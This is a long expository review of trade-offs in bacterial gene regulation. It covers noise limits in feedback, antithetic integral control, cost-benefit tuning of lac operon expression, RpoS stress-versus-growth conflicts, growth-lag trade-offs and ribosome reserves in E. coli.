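Lestas and colleagues limited the noise in one component. Ripsman, Kell and Hilfinger (2025), in *Using stationary information flows to prove kinetic uncertainty relations in biochemical control*, asked whether a network can quieten all its components at once. They proved that it cannot, for networks of any size in which each component decays at random and affects the production of any component except itself. If component i has Fano factor Fᵢ and average lifetime τᵢ, then

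Σ (Fᵢ − 1)/τᵢ ≥ 0.

Any component with F below 1 makes a negative contribution, so at least one other must have F above 1. That increase in noise can be small if the noisier component turns over quickly. For example, if feedback halves a protein's variance through a regulator that lasts a tenth as long, the formula requires the regulator's F to be only 1.05. Ripsman and colleagues think the true increase is larger, because their bound is loose when lifetimes are similar. A noisy molecule in a cell is therefore not always a sign of poor control, since its fluctuations may be keeping something else steady.

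The same paper shows that precision requires energy. In a network of this kind at thermodynamic equilibrium, where every reaction runs equally often in both directions, no component can have F below 1. To bring F below 1, a cell must use energy to keep driving reactions in one direction. The proof does not quantify this energy, and it does not cover reactions that change two components at once, such as the binding of two proteins.

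There is a price even when the controller adds no noise of its own. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, compared a component with and without feedback, measuring its variance, its sensitivity to an outside signal and the time it takes to settle. Writing V, K and T for the ratios of these quantities with feedback to those without it, they found

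VT/K² > 1/2.

If sensitivity and speed stay the same, feedback can thus at most halve the variance. For a tenfold smaller standard deviation (V = 0.01), the component would have to settle more than 50 times as slowly or lose at least 86% of its sensitivity. The derivation covers two-component systems close to a steady state, and numerical sampling supports the inequality for larger ones. It applies where the signal acts directly on only the controlled component. A cell can give up sensitivity where it only needs a steady level, but not in a sensory circuit.

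### A controller made of two molecules

Integral feedback brings the average back to the set point after a lasting disturbance, but it does not necessarily make individual cells more alike. Modi, Dey and Singh (2021) report in *Noise suppression in stochastic genetic circuits using PID controllers* that integral feedback has no effect on the noise from random gene expression in their models. Feedback proportional to the error lowers that noise but also reduces sensitivity.

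Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2016), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, showed how to keep the average level of a molecule, X, exact even when molecules are few. This looks hard because the usual equations assume smooth concentrations. Their solution uses two controller molecules, Z₁ and Z₂, that eliminate each other.

| Reaction | Rate | Role |
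|---|---|---|
| The cell makes Z₁ | μ | Reference |
| X causes the cell to make Z₂ | θX | Measurement |
| Z₁ and Z₂ eliminate each other | ηZ₁Z₂ | Comparison |
| Z₁ drives the network that makes X | kZ₁ | Correction |

With angle brackets for averages, the two controller molecules change as follows:

d⟨Z₁⟩/dt = μ − η⟨Z₁Z₂⟩

d⟨Z₂⟩/dt = θ⟨X⟩ − η⟨Z₁Z₂⟩

The troublesome term is ⟨Z₁Z₂⟩. It depends on how the two numbers fluctuate together, and an equation for it would bring in further averages of the same sort, without end. But each elimination removes one molecule of each kind, so the term is identical in both equations and disappears when we subtract one from the other:

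d(⟨Z₁⟩ − ⟨Z₂⟩)/dt = μ − θ⟨X⟩.

The difference between the numbers of the two molecules is a running total of the error. When it stops changing, ⟨X⟩ must equal μ/θ, whatever the other rates are. This holds even with only a handful of molecules, as long as the system settles. Briat and colleagues also found that random noise can stabilise some circuits that would otherwise oscillate.

### The controller in living bacteria

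Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built such a controller in *E. coli*. They took a sigma factor, SigW, and its inhibitor, RsiW, from another bacterium. SigW, acting as Z₁, switched on the genes for the regulator AraC and for a fluorescent protein that made AraC's level visible. AraC switched on production of RsiW, which bound and inactivated SigW.

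The researchers disturbed the circuit by having the cells produce a protease that destroyed AraC and the fluorescent protein. Fluorescence fell by more than 40% in most conditions in control cells without the feedback, but hardly changed in cells with it. In a second version, the circuit controlled an enzyme the cells needed for growth. When the temperature dropped from 37 °C to 30 °C, cells with feedback maintained their growth rate at the tested setting, while the others slowed considerably.

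The feedback kept average output steady when the protease reduced AraC, but only within about a threefold range of output, and it tended to increase variation between cells.

Aoki and colleagues also proved that any controller able to give exact adaptation in an arbitrary, noisy network must contain this two-molecule arrangement. The result constrains natural circuits less than controllers engineered to work in any network, because evolution shapes a circuit inside one particular cell, where near-perfect adaptation may be enough. Other designs also work when there is no noise. The two-molecule arrangement occurs in several natural pathways, but its presence alone does not show why it evolved.

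### Leaks, delays and oscillations

The exact result assumes that Z₁ and Z₂ disappear only by eliminating each other. In a growing cell, both also become diluted as the volume increases, so the running total slowly fades. If dilution removes each at a rate δ, the last equation becomes

d(⟨Z₁⟩ − ⟨Z₂⟩)/dt = μ − θ⟨X⟩ − δ(⟨Z₁⟩ − ⟨Z₂⟩),

and some error remains. Aoki's group chose stable proteins for this reason, and their simulations suggested that the error could be small.

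Stronger feedback corrects more of a lasting disturbance but can destabilise the loop. Olsman, Baetica and colleagues show in *Hard Limits and Performance Tradeoffs in a Class of Sequestration Feedback Systems* (2018) that simple relations between the rates determine stability, speed, steady-state error and leakiness. In one noise-free version of the loop, Z₁ drives an intermediate, the intermediate drives X, and Z₁ and Z₂ bind almost instantly. If all the molecules disappear only by dilution, this loop begins to oscillate once its gain for lasting disturbances reaches 8, so at least a ninth of a small, lasting disturbance stays uncorrected. If the intermediate turns over ten times faster, the permitted gain rises to about 24 and the remaining error can fall to 4%, but the cell must then make the intermediate ten times as fast to keep its level the same.

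The chemotaxis circuit needs constant turnover of methyl groups to adapt quickly, just as the heat-shock circuit needs constant turnover of σ32 to respond quickly. In Barkai and Leibler's model, doubling the activity of both CheR and CheB makes adaptation twice as fast at the same set point. It also doubles the rate at which the cell uses up methyl groups, which come from a donor molecule that takes ATP to make. The cell uses them up even when the concentration of attractant is constant.

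### Precise genes and cheap genes

For most genes, a cell can trade resources for precision more simply, without feedback. It can make 1,000 copies of a protein from a few messenger RNAs translated many times each, or from many messenger RNAs translated a few times each. In the standard model with short-lived messenger RNAs, the variance of the protein number is (1 + b) times its mean, where b is the average number of proteins made per messenger RNA.

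| Messages made per protein lifetime | Proteins per message | Standard deviation of protein level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 32% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.5% |

Making a protein from fewer messages saves material and energy but produces the protein in larger bursts. How much precision selection should favour depends on how much the variation harms the cell. For small deviations around an optimum, the average harm is proportional to the variance, which falls roughly as one over the number of messages, M, as long as each message yields many proteins. If the harm is a/M and making the messages imposes a burden of cM, the total is lowest at M = √(a/c). A gene whose fluctuations do 100 times as much harm should therefore make only ten times as many messages. On this account, even a well-tuned cell tolerates a lot of noise in most of its proteins.

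Measurements are broadly consistent with this picture. Hinczewski and Thirumalai cite a survey of yeast in which proteins that start translation, build ribosomes or break down other proteins were less noisy than most. Lestas and colleagues point out that most processes measured in single cells vary widely, and that cells are known for precision because of a few central processes in which they can sustain very many events. Low noise in essential proteins could still be a by-product of their abundance, which lowers relative noise whether or not selection acts on noise.

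A fairer test is to compare genes with the same average protein level and look for any that are less noisy than the rest. *Origin and Consequences of the Relationship between Protein Mean and Variance* found none with noise significantly below the general trend. It suggests that either physical constraints mean that further suppression would take too many resources, or cells have evolved networks that work despite the fluctuations. The chemotaxis circuit, for example, still adapts precisely even when its small number of CheR molecules varies. If the second explanation is right, a cell can be robust to noise without using resources to remove it, and some of the remaining variation may even be useful as a source of diversity.

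## Tuning the amount of a protein: laboratory tests of optimality

The average amount of a protein involves a simpler trade-off than its noise. Too little protein leaves a task undone, while making too much takes resources from the rest of the cell. If experimenters can measure both effects on growth, they can calculate the best amount and check whether evolution reaches it. The classic attempt used the *lac* genes of *E. coli*, three neighbouring genes that let the cell live on lactose, the sugar in milk. Their products include the permease LacY, which carries lactose through the membrane, and the enzyme LacZ, which splits it into two simpler sugars. The repressor LacI binds the DNA and blocks transcription of all three genes until lactose enters the cell.

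### Benefit minus cost

Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, described the growth advantage that a cell gets from its Lac proteins as a benefit minus a cost:

f(Z) = dZ − cZ/(1 − Z/M).

Z is the amount of protein, scaled so that a normal cell with its *lac* genes fully switched on has Z = 1. The benefit is proportional to Z, with a slope d that rises with the lactose concentration. The burden begins at c per unit of protein and becomes steeper as Z approaches M, where the cell would have nothing left to make the proteins it needs to grow.

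At the best level, a little more protein adds as much cost as benefit. The slope of the cost curve is c/(1 − Z/M)², and setting this equal to d gives

Z* = M(1 − √(c/d)).

If d is below c, the burden of even the first few molecules exceeds their benefit. The best level is then zero, and selection should favour cells that lose the protein.

To measure how much expression alone slows growth, Dekel and Alon grew cells on glycerol, a mediocre food, and switched the *lac* genes on with IPTG, a chemical that disables the repressor but that cells cannot digest. Full expression slowed growth by about 4.5%. To measure the benefit, they kept the genes fully on and added lactose, which turned this deficit into an advantage of 10 or 11%. With c = 0.02, M = 1.8 and d = 0.17L/(L + 0.4), where L is the lactose concentration in millimolar (mM), the formula reproduces these figures.

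At 0.1 mM lactose, for example, d is 0.034 and √(c/d) is 0.77, so the best level is 1.8 × 0.23, or about 0.42 of the normal full amount. Below about 0.053 mM, a cell should make none of the protein.

| Lactose (mM) | d | Best level (normal full level = 1) | Growth lost by staying at the normal full level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.42 | 1.4% |
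| 0.6 | 0.102 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.157 | 1.16 | 0.5% |

Dekel and Alon then let populations evolve at several lactose concentrations for about 500 generations. They diluted each culture a hundredfold every day, which allows between six and seven generations a day. IPTG kept the genes fully on, so only mutations could change the amount of protein. Within a few hundred generations, the populations reached roughly the predicted protein levels, and those without lactose lost their LacZ activity. The activity per LacZ molecule stayed the same, so selection had changed only the amount of the enzyme.

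The protein levels fit the model better than the speed of evolution does. A mutant that grows 1.4% faster than its neighbours doubles relative to them about every 70 generations, so in 500 generations it gains roughly 150-fold. It could take over in that time only if it made up nearly 1% of the population at the start. Perhaps such mutants were common, or perhaps the mutations also helped in some other way. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Microbial Evolution Experiments and Optimal Gene Circuit Design*, the physicist Gore points out that cultures diluted once a day spend much of their time not growing at all. A mutant that dies more slowly in that period, or starts growing again sooner afterwards, also leaves more descendants.

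### What makes the proteins costly

Gore's more basic objection is that the evidence for a steepening cost was weak. Single measurements of growth varied by 3 or 4%, about as much as the whole effect, so Dekel and Alon had to average at least 48 cultures per point. A straight line would have fitted the averages almost as well. Terry Hwa, another physicist, later measured the cost of useless protein and found that it rises in a straight line until such protein makes up about 30% of the cell's total.

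This matters because no intermediate amount of protein is optimal if the burden and the benefit both rise in a straight line. The cell should make as much protein as it can if the benefit rises faster, and none if the burden does. Gore suspects that the benefit levels off, since a cell can use only so much sugar. Dekel and Alon could not rule this out, because they varied lactose but measured the benefit only at full expression.

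Researchers also disagree about whether *E. coli* loses growth by making the *lac* proteins or through what the proteins do once made. *The Cost of Expression of Escherichia coli lac Operon Proteins* studied cells that expressed the genes without lactose, and attributed the slower growth to transcription or translation, not to wasted amino acids or harmful protein activity. Eames and Kortemme (2012), in *Cost-benefit tradeoffs in engineered lac operons*, tested 27 redesigned versions of the *lac* genes, some with *lacZ* rewritten so that ribosomes could translate it more easily. They found that the growth loss rose in proportion to the activity of the permease, and that protein production was not its main source.

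Perfeito, Ghozzi and colleagues (2011), in *Nonlinear Fitness Landscape of a Molecular Pathway*, offer the best way to reconcile these results. They competed thirteen mutants with different *lac* expression against a strain that lacked the genes. Without IPTG, expression reduced fitness slightly, in proportion to the amount of protein. With IPTG, the reduction was much larger and rose ever more steeply with the amount of protein, except in a control strain without LacY, which showed only the small reduction. LacY brings in a proton with every molecule it carries, and the cell must use ATP to pump the protons out or become more acidic. Lactose has the same effect. A mutant that could import lactose but not digest it grew more slowly when lactose was present.

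The steepening comes from a feedback loop. Transport slows growth, and a slowly growing cell dilutes its contents less, so permease and protons accumulate and slow growth further. In the model of Perfeito and colleagues, growth eventually drops abruptly, and beyond that point steady growth is impossible.

Dekel and Alon raised expression with IPTG, so their cost curve probably includes some of this transport. If so, the curve has roughly the right shape but can't be interpreted as the burden of making protein. Their central claim still holds, because it requires only a cost that eventually outgrows the benefit. Models of how cells divide their resources usually assume that the cost comes from making protein, and *Understanding and mathematical modelling of cellular resource allocation in microorganisms* presents the *lac* result as a warning for these models.

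The fitness reduction from expressing a protein also varies. In *The cost of evolved constitutive lac gene expression*, half of the evolved strains without a working repressor expressed the *lac* genes more strongly in glucose than their ancestor did, but stronger expression was not associated with lower fitness. Other mutations may have compensated, or the fitness reduction may have an upper limit.

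### A test that does not need the model

*Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* (Poelwijk, Heyning and colleagues, 2011) located the optimum without assuming how much expression slows growth. The experiment used two compounds to separate lactose's roles as signal and food. IPTG switched the genes on but provided no food, while Pgal fed cells that had LacZ but left the genes off. Varying the two independently allowed the best expression level to be determined directly from growth rates. Without Pgal, cells grew fastest with no IPTG. The best IPTG dose was about 5 micromolar (μM) at 100 μM Pgal, about 30 μM at 240 μM Pgal, and 200 μM or more at higher Pgal concentrations. These results show that an intermediate optimum exists, whatever its cause.

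They then let populations evolve for about 800 generations in mismatched conditions, in which the signal called for the wrong amount of protein.

| IPTG (μM) | Pgal (μM) | Predicted change in expression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | Increase | Reached the optimum in about 200 generations |
| 2 | 350 | Increase | Reached its final level after more than 600 generations |
| 220 | 350 | None | No significant change |
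| 220 | 0 | Decrease | Fell, but several hundred generations later than the fastest increase |
| 0 | 0 | None | No change |

From the speed at which the mutants spread, Poelwijk and colleagues estimated an advantage of about 6.7% per generation for lower expression, compared with 5.5% for higher expression in the first row, so weak selection does not explain why the decrease came late. Many different mutations can raise expression by damaging a repressor or its binding site, but fewer can lower it, so the population had to wait longer for one. Two populations under the same pressure can thus differ for hundreds of generations merely because different mutations are available to them.

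The first two rows show that 2 μM IPTG, which barely raises expression, cut the advantage of further increases from 5.5% to 1.3%. At a somewhat higher level of Pgal, cells got more than half of the full benefit at 5 μM IPTG, where expression was still very low. The benefit must therefore level off early, as Gore proposed. The original model's straight line does not capture this, and Poelwijk and colleagues found that an adapted version of the model failed at low expression.

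In other populations, the demand alternated between high and low expression. The ideal cell would have evolved a stronger response to the signal, but expression instead shifted up or down in both conditions together. Within a few hundred generations, selection had tuned the expression level without redesigning its regulation.

### Broad peaks

A difference between the natural protein level and the best one matters only if it noticeably slows growth. In the original *lac* model at 0.6 mM lactose, a cell that makes 10% too much or too little protein loses only about 0.13% of its growth rate, and one that makes half the right amount loses 2%. Near a smooth peak, the loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors barely slow growth.

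Some natural genes tolerate far larger errors. Bergen, Olsen and Fay (2016), in *Divergent MLS1 Promoters Lie on a Fitness Plateau for Gene Expression*, took the control region of one metabolic gene from eight yeast species and put each version in front of the gene in baker's yeast. The versions differed in how strongly and how quickly they switched the gene on, but only one, which barely switched it on, caused a detectable loss of fitness.

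Laboratory assays can miss small fitness differences. *Fitness effects of altering gene expression noise in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* compared 43 versions of the control region of *TDH3*, a gene for a glycolytic enzyme, and measured fitness to within about 0.2%. That is unusually precise, but still not enough to detect the 0.13% loss in the *lac* example. Selection in a large population can act on much smaller differences, so a plateau in a laboratory assay may contain fitness differences that matter over evolutionary time.

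For other genes, growth rate peaks more sharply around the best protein level. According to *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks*, *E. coli* grows fastest at its natural level of ATPase, an enzyme complex that makes ATP. Experiments on glycolytic enzymes in the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* gave similar results. These enzymes are central to the cell's energy supply, so selection on their levels has probably been strong and nearly constant.

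Researchers may pick such genes because they expect an optimum, so surveys of many genes are fairer. Keren and colleagues carried out the best-known one in 2016, varying the expression of about 100 yeast genes over a 500-fold range. They replaced each gene's control region with one of 120 synthetic ones and grew the competing strains in a single pool, as described in *Empirical mean-noise fitness landscapes reveal the fitness impact of gene expression noise*, which reanalysed 85 of the genes. In one of the two environments tested, some other level of expression gave faster growth than the natural level for about 20% of the genes, and the survey found no clear improvement for the rest. This is good evidence that most natural levels suit that environment tolerably well, but it does not show that they are the best possible, because the result would be the same if a broad range of levels gave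 nearly equal growth.

Keren and colleagues also found that expression varies less from cell to cell in genes where a small change in level has a large effect on growth. This fits the argument that precision is worth the resources it takes only where variation does real harm.

Two newer methods extend this work to many genes. Mathis, Otto and Reynolds (2021), in *A simplified strategy for titrating gene expression*, used 5,927 guide RNAs to turn down 88 *E. coli* genes by varying amounts and measured the effect on growth. The technique only lowers expression, so it covers one side of each peak. *A genome‐scale yeast library with inducible expression of individual genes* (2021) found that essential yeast genes with low natural expression tolerate a reduction better than those with high expression. Earlier collections of weakened genes, one covering 842 genes, show the same pattern.

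One possible reason is insurance of the kind that Haaland and colleagues described for fat in small birds. The amount of a scarce protein varies more from cell to cell, and running out of an essential one is far worse than carrying a small surplus. Since a few spare molecules hardly burden the cell, selection could favour a wide margin. We would also expect this finding if the surplus serves no purpose but burdens cells too little for selection to remove it.

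### Regulation that works for some foods and fails for others

*Cost–benefit theory and optimal design of gene regulation functions* (Kalisky, Dekel and Alon, 2007) extended the theory from a gene's optimal expression level in one condition to the whole curve that relates its expression to its signal. A curve can be optimal at one point and suboptimal at others, and this seems to be common.

Towbin, Korem and colleagues (2017), in *Optimality and sub-optimality in a bacterial growth law*, studied a control that *E. coli* uses for many foods. A small molecule called cAMP activates the regulator CRP, which raises the expression of hundreds of proteins, including many that take up and break down food. When carbon compounds build up inside the cell, cAMP falls, and so does the expression of these proteins. To break this feedback loop, the researchers used a strain that could not make cAMP, supplied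 different amounts from outside, and compared the fastest growth they could obtain with that of normal cells.

On lactose, normal cells came within 3% of the best growth rate, and they stayed close to it even when a drug partly blocked lactose import. On glucose, maltose, arabinose and sorbitol, they came within 5%. But on glycerol, galactose and pyruvate, lower CRP activity increased growth by 20% to 100%, far more than the losses of a fraction of a percent in the *lac* model.

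A simple model explains the failures. The loop produces the best division of resources if the enzymes for a food rise in proportion to CRP activity. Proportionality fails for glycerol and pyruvate because cells make some of the proteins for them even without CRP, and for galactose because expression of the main genes peaks at intermediate cAMP. Towbin and colleagues confirmed this with two genetic changes. Normal control on sorbitol stopped being optimal when they added a second, independently controlled set of sorbitol genes, and control on galactose became optimal when they deleted a repressor that causes the peak in the galactose genes.

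This evidence is unusually strong, because most explanations of poor design are only plausible stories. It shows how the circuit goes wrong, but not why selection left it that way. Towbin and colleagues suggest that the odd controls help in other conditions. The galactose circuit switches on faster, which is useful if galactose comes and goes, and spare capacity to take up pyruvate lets cells eat it together with lactose. Adding pyruvate sped up growth on lactose, while adding sorbitol did not, which supports the second idea. On this view the cAMP loop is a rule of thumb, and a more accurate one would need more regulators.

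The same rule fails on glucose if the cell's nitrogen comes from a poor source such as the amino acid arginine. *Glucose becomes one of the worst carbon sources for E.coli* found that cells then have too little cAMP, and that adding some speeds up growth without noticeably harming survival under stress or final yield. Better survival and higher yield were the most obvious benefits that slow growth might have had, so not finding them makes it more likely that the slow growth is simply a regulatory mistake.

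Selection quickly eliminates *E. coli*'s suboptimal growth on glycerol. In 2002 Ibarra and colleagues reported that *E. coli* kept on glycerol evolved towards the optimum that a computer model of its metabolism had predicted. Towbin and colleagues note that strains evolved on glycerol grow faster with less cAMP, as their own measurements would suggest. Neither a hard limit nor a shortage of suitable mutations kept the ancestor slow.

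Price, Deutschbauer and colleagues (2013), in *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria*, looked for misregulation across almost a whole genome. They disabled genes one at a time in the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis* and tracked the mutants in 187 experiments. For 24% of the genes, cells did better in some condition without the gene. More than half of these genes were important in another condition, so the cell had a use for them but failed to switch them off when they did harm. In 14 comparisons between conditions, changes in a gene's expression barely correlated with changes in its importance. Under copper stress, for instance, 22 genes became important, but the cells reduced the expression of 12 of them.

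Protein held in reserve for a change in conditions is a natural explanation for smaller swings in expression, but it should not reverse their direction. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* estimates that such reserves make up at least 13% of *E. coli*'s protein. Price and colleagues instead attribute the mismatch between expression and need to indirect control. Only about 4% of the proteins in a typical bacterium regulate transcription, so many genes must be controlled by signals that have little to do with their function. Such a signal works when it happens to coincide with the need for the gene, as it may in the wild, but leads to the wrong level of expression in a flask.

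Disabling a gene shows only whether making no protein is better than making the natural amount, so the test would miss a gene expressed at three times its best level if that were still better than none. The true share of genes expressed at the wrong level in these flasks is therefore probably higher than 24%, although many of the errors may be small.

### Inferring the ancestor's environment

Even if evolution tunes protein levels to the environment, we can hardly use the natural level of the *lac* proteins to infer the lactose concentration in which it evolved, let alone the mix of concentrations that a gut bacterium meets. The table gives 0.6 mM lactose as the concentration at which the normal full level is best, but a cell with this level loses only about 0.5% of its growth, or less, anywhere between 0.2 and 5 mM. The estimate also depends on how much expressing the proteins slows growth,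 which changes with the medium. In the experiments of Poelwijk and colleagues, full expression without any benefit slowed growth by about 18%, four times as much as Dekel and Alon had measured.

The repressor, LacI, is more informative. If the ancestors of *E. coli* had always had plenty of lactose, a broken LacI would have done no harm, and Poelwijk and colleagues estimate that mutation alone would have spread broken versions through the whole population in about a million generations. The fact that *E. coli* still has a working repressor therefore suggests that lactose was often absent.

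If a population grows up to twice as fast after a small change in regulation, and evolves faster growth in the laboratory, it probably did not spend long periods under selection for rapid growth on that food alone. *E. coli* probably met glycerol, galactose and pyruvate mostly in mixtures, in small amounts or briefly. The near-perfect results on lactose and glucose fit a history in which those sugars mattered more, but they are weaker evidence about past selection, because a general rule can happen to work well on a sugar that selection never tuned it for.

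## Fast growth against survival: stress resistance, lag and spare protein

*E. coli* may grow slowly on some foods because it reserves some of its protein for other purposes. Growth depends heavily on ribosomes. *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments* (Mori, Schink and colleagues, 2017) uses a model in which ribosomes and their helper proteins can make up at most 48% of a cell's protein. Unneeded protein reduces that share. Normal cells already hold about 7% in spare ribosomes, which leaves 41%, so a further 4.1% of unneeded protein slows growth by a tenth. A cell that prepares for starvation, acid or a change of food therefore grows more slowly in the meantime.

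RNA polymerase is another shared resource. The sigma factor RpoD directs it to most of the genes for growth, while RpoS directs it to general stress genes, much as σ32 directs it to the heat-shock genes. According to *Compensatory Evolution of Gene Regulation in Response to Stress*, RpoS coordinates up to 10% of the genome when cells starve or encounter acid or high salt. Each polymerase carries only one sigma factor at a time, so if polymerases are scarce, as the paper assumes, extra RpoS leaves fewer for the genes for taking up and using nutrients.

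### What cells gain by losing RpoS

Thomas Ferenci's group in Sydney studied this conflict in chemostats, vessels in which fresh medium flows in and culture flows out at a constant rate. The cells have to grow as fast as the outflow removes them, on a meagre supply of glucose. When *E. coli* grows slowly on scarce glucose, it switches on RpoS-dependent genes about as strongly as it does in outright starvation.

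*rpoS Mutations and Loss of General Stress Resistance in Escherichia coli Populations* (Notley-McRobb, King and Ferenci, 2002) reports that mutants without working RpoS took over slow-growing cultures within ten generations. If such mutants started at 0.1% of the population, they would have to grow about twice as fast as normal cells to reach 50% in that time. The mutants in the *lac* experiments had advantages of only a few per cent.

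King, Ishihama and colleagues (2004), in *A Regulatory Trade-Off as a Source of Strain Variation*, compared six strains with a working *rpoS*, the gene for RpoS. Strains with more RpoS survived better in strong acid and in plain water, but they competed poorly for scarce glucose and could use fewer foods. Two high-RpoS strains could use only 31 and 24 of the 95 substances tested, while several others could use 47 to 50. Disabling *rpoS* let both strains use far more foods but removed their resistance to stress.

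The same experiments support the idea of competition for polymerase. Strains with more RpoS expressed a typical stress gene more strongly (with one exception) and *lacZ*, which depends on RpoD, more weakly, even though the amount of RpoD hardly differed between strains. In a shared chemostat, the laboratory strain MG1655, which has little RpoS, at first outcompeted BW2952, which has a lot. This reversed when mutants without RpoS appeared among the BW2952 cells. When King and colleagues started the competition with *rpoS* mutants of both strains, neither had an initial advantage, so RpoS accounts for most of the original difference.

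The advantage of losing *rpoS* depends on the strain. *RpoS role in virulence and fitness in enteropathogenic Escherichia coli* describes 24-hour competition experiments under phosphate shortage. In a laboratory strain with high RpoS, an *rpoS* mutant outcompeted its parent by ten to one, but in one disease-causing strain the mutant did slightly worse than its parent.

### How much natural strains differ

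Ferenci, Galbiati and colleagues (2011), in *The constancy of global regulation across a species*, measured RpoS in 31 strains from a standard collection of natural isolates. Nine had none, because mutations had disabled the gene, and five had three to seven times as much as MG1655. In chemostats, the two tested strains with the most RpoS accumulated large numbers of *rpoS* mutants within three days. But a strain's RpoS level was only loosely related to how fast it lost RpoS, as one strain with fairly high RpoS lost it slowly and another with little lost it fast.

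Many bacterial strains that lack RpoS may have lost it in the laboratory, where conditions can favour its loss. Snyder, Gordon and Stoebel (2012), in *Escherichia coli Lacking RpoS Are Rare in Natural Populations of Non-Pathogens*, found that only 2% of strains lacked RpoS in a collection handled in a way that limited this problem. Chiang, Dong and colleagues screened 2,040 isolates from Lake Ontario beaches and nearby sources of faecal pollution, and confirmed complete loss of RpoS in six.

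Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research progress in the functions and polymorphism of the bacterial stress response*, interpret the variation in *rpoS* as an adaptive trade-off. This is plausible for differences in the amount of RpoS, since a strain often exposed to acid should need more of it. But the more careful surveys suggest that losing RpoS completely, though a large advantage in a chemostat, seldom helps for long in nature. If so, the normal stress response is a hedged design, while the chemostat mutant is tuned to a narrow set of conditions.

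### The delay after fast growth

Fast-growing cells can also be slow to change foods. In *A universal trade-off between growth and lag in fluctuating environments*, Basan and colleagues (2020) switched *E. coli* abruptly from one carbon source to another, such as from glucose to acetate. Growth often stopped for hours, a delay called lag. The faster the cells had grown before the switch, the longer the lag. It lasts about five hours after glucose, but cells growing slowly on the sugar mannose need much less time, according to the review *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*.

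The explanation is that cells run the chemistry in opposite directions on glucose and acetate. Glycolysis breaks glucose down into small molecules, but cells on acetate have to run the chain in reverse, a process called gluconeogenesis, to make the sugar phosphates they need as building material. Most of the enzymes work in both directions, but a few steps are practically irreversible and need a separate enzyme for each direction. For instance, PFK adds a phosphate group to fructose 6-phosphate, and Fbp removes it. If both enzymes are active at once, the cell converts the same molecules back and forth and wastes ATP.

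Cells that grow fast on glucose have plenty of enzymes for the downward direction and few for the upward one. After the switch, little material reaches the top of the chain, and some of it flows back down. The cell therefore runs short of the compounds it needs to build the missing enzymes. In both measurements and the model of *Glycolysis/gluconeogenesis specialization in microbes is driven by biochemical constraints of flux sensing*, fructose 6-phosphate stays scarce throughout the lag, and enzyme levels change mostly towards the end.

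Basan and colleagues confirmed their own model's predictions for many other switches in *E. coli*, and also in baker's yeast and the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. Three species that all ferment sugars are still limited evidence for calling the trade-off "universal". The trade-off is also asymmetric. *E. coli* switches much faster from acetate-like foods to sugars than in the other direction, so its metabolism is better prepared for sugar to arrive than to run out.

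*Phenotypic bistability in Escherichia coli's central carbon metabolism* explains the lag differently: only a few cells manage the switch, and the rest go dormant. If 10% of cells resumed growth at once and doubled every two hours, the culture would appear to pause for about 6.6 hours, even though no growing cell had waited. In this study too, cells that grew very fast on glucose were the least able to switch. The two accounts differ on what a single cell could achieve, because here extra Fbp raised the share of cells that switched, so normal cells do not switch as well as they could.

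Whether a shorter lag makes up for slower growth depends on how long the glucose lasts. Suppose a strain grows 0.2 per hour more slowly on glucose but has a lag three hours shorter when it switches to acetate, where cells grow at 0.3 per hour. The shorter lag adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the logarithm of population size, and the slower growth cancels that gain after 4.5 hours on glucose. The strain with the shorter lag therefore does better if glucose usually runs out in less than 4.5 hours.

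*Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments* (2025) extends this reasoning to foods that change partly at random, and finds that its model populations evolve towards a stable division of protein between growth and readiness. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* (2025) derives a similar relation between growth and lag from a very small metabolic model. This makes the trade-off less likely to depend on a peculiarity of *E. coli*. Neither model shows that real populations have reached the best balance.

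Harvard Medical School's *Universal Trade-off* also reports the suggestion that cells grow slowly on certain foods because those foods signal unstable surroundings. This would fit the slow growth that Towbin and colleagues measured on glycerol and pyruvate. If the suggestion is right, cells that evolve faster growth on those foods should cope less well with change.

### Spare ribosomes

Protein in reserve can shorten the delay when conditions improve. Mori and colleagues start from a regularity that biologists have measured across many foods:

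φ = φ₀ + λ/ν.

Here φ is the share of the cell's protein in ribosomes and their helpers, λ is the growth rate, and ν, about 6 per hour, reflects how fast ribosomes work. If every ribosome worked at full speed, this share would only need to be λ/ν. The rest, φ₀, is the 7% reserve. When growth is very slow, up to 80% of the ribosomes are idle.

When rich food reaches a starving cell, the spare ribosomes start work at once, and growth jumps to λ₀ = νφ₀, or about 0.43 per hour. It then climbs as the cell builds more ribosomes. The reserve still takes up space, so it lowers the final rate to λ_f = ν(0.48 − φ₀). If the feast lasts for a time T, the cells' total mass multiplies by

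W = 1 + (λ₀/λ_f)(e^(λ_f·T) − 1).

| Reserve (share of protein) | Growth rate at first (per hour) | Final growth rate (per hour) | Growth in 1 hour | In 3 hours | In 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12 | 2.78 | 1.7-fold | 183-fold | 47,100-fold |
| 7% | 0.42 | 2.48 | 2.9-fold | 289-fold | 40,900-fold |
| 15% | 0.91 | 1.99 | 3.9-fold | 181-fold | 9,700-fold |

The longer the feast, the smaller the best reserve. For feasts of more than about an hour, W is roughly proportional to λ₀e^(−λ₀T), which is largest when λ₀ = 1/T. The reserve of normal *E. coli* is therefore best for a feast of about 2.3 hours. The flow of nutrients from the small to the large intestine peaks after a meal and drops within a few hours, and Mori and colleagues suggest that selection may have matched the reserve to this cycle.

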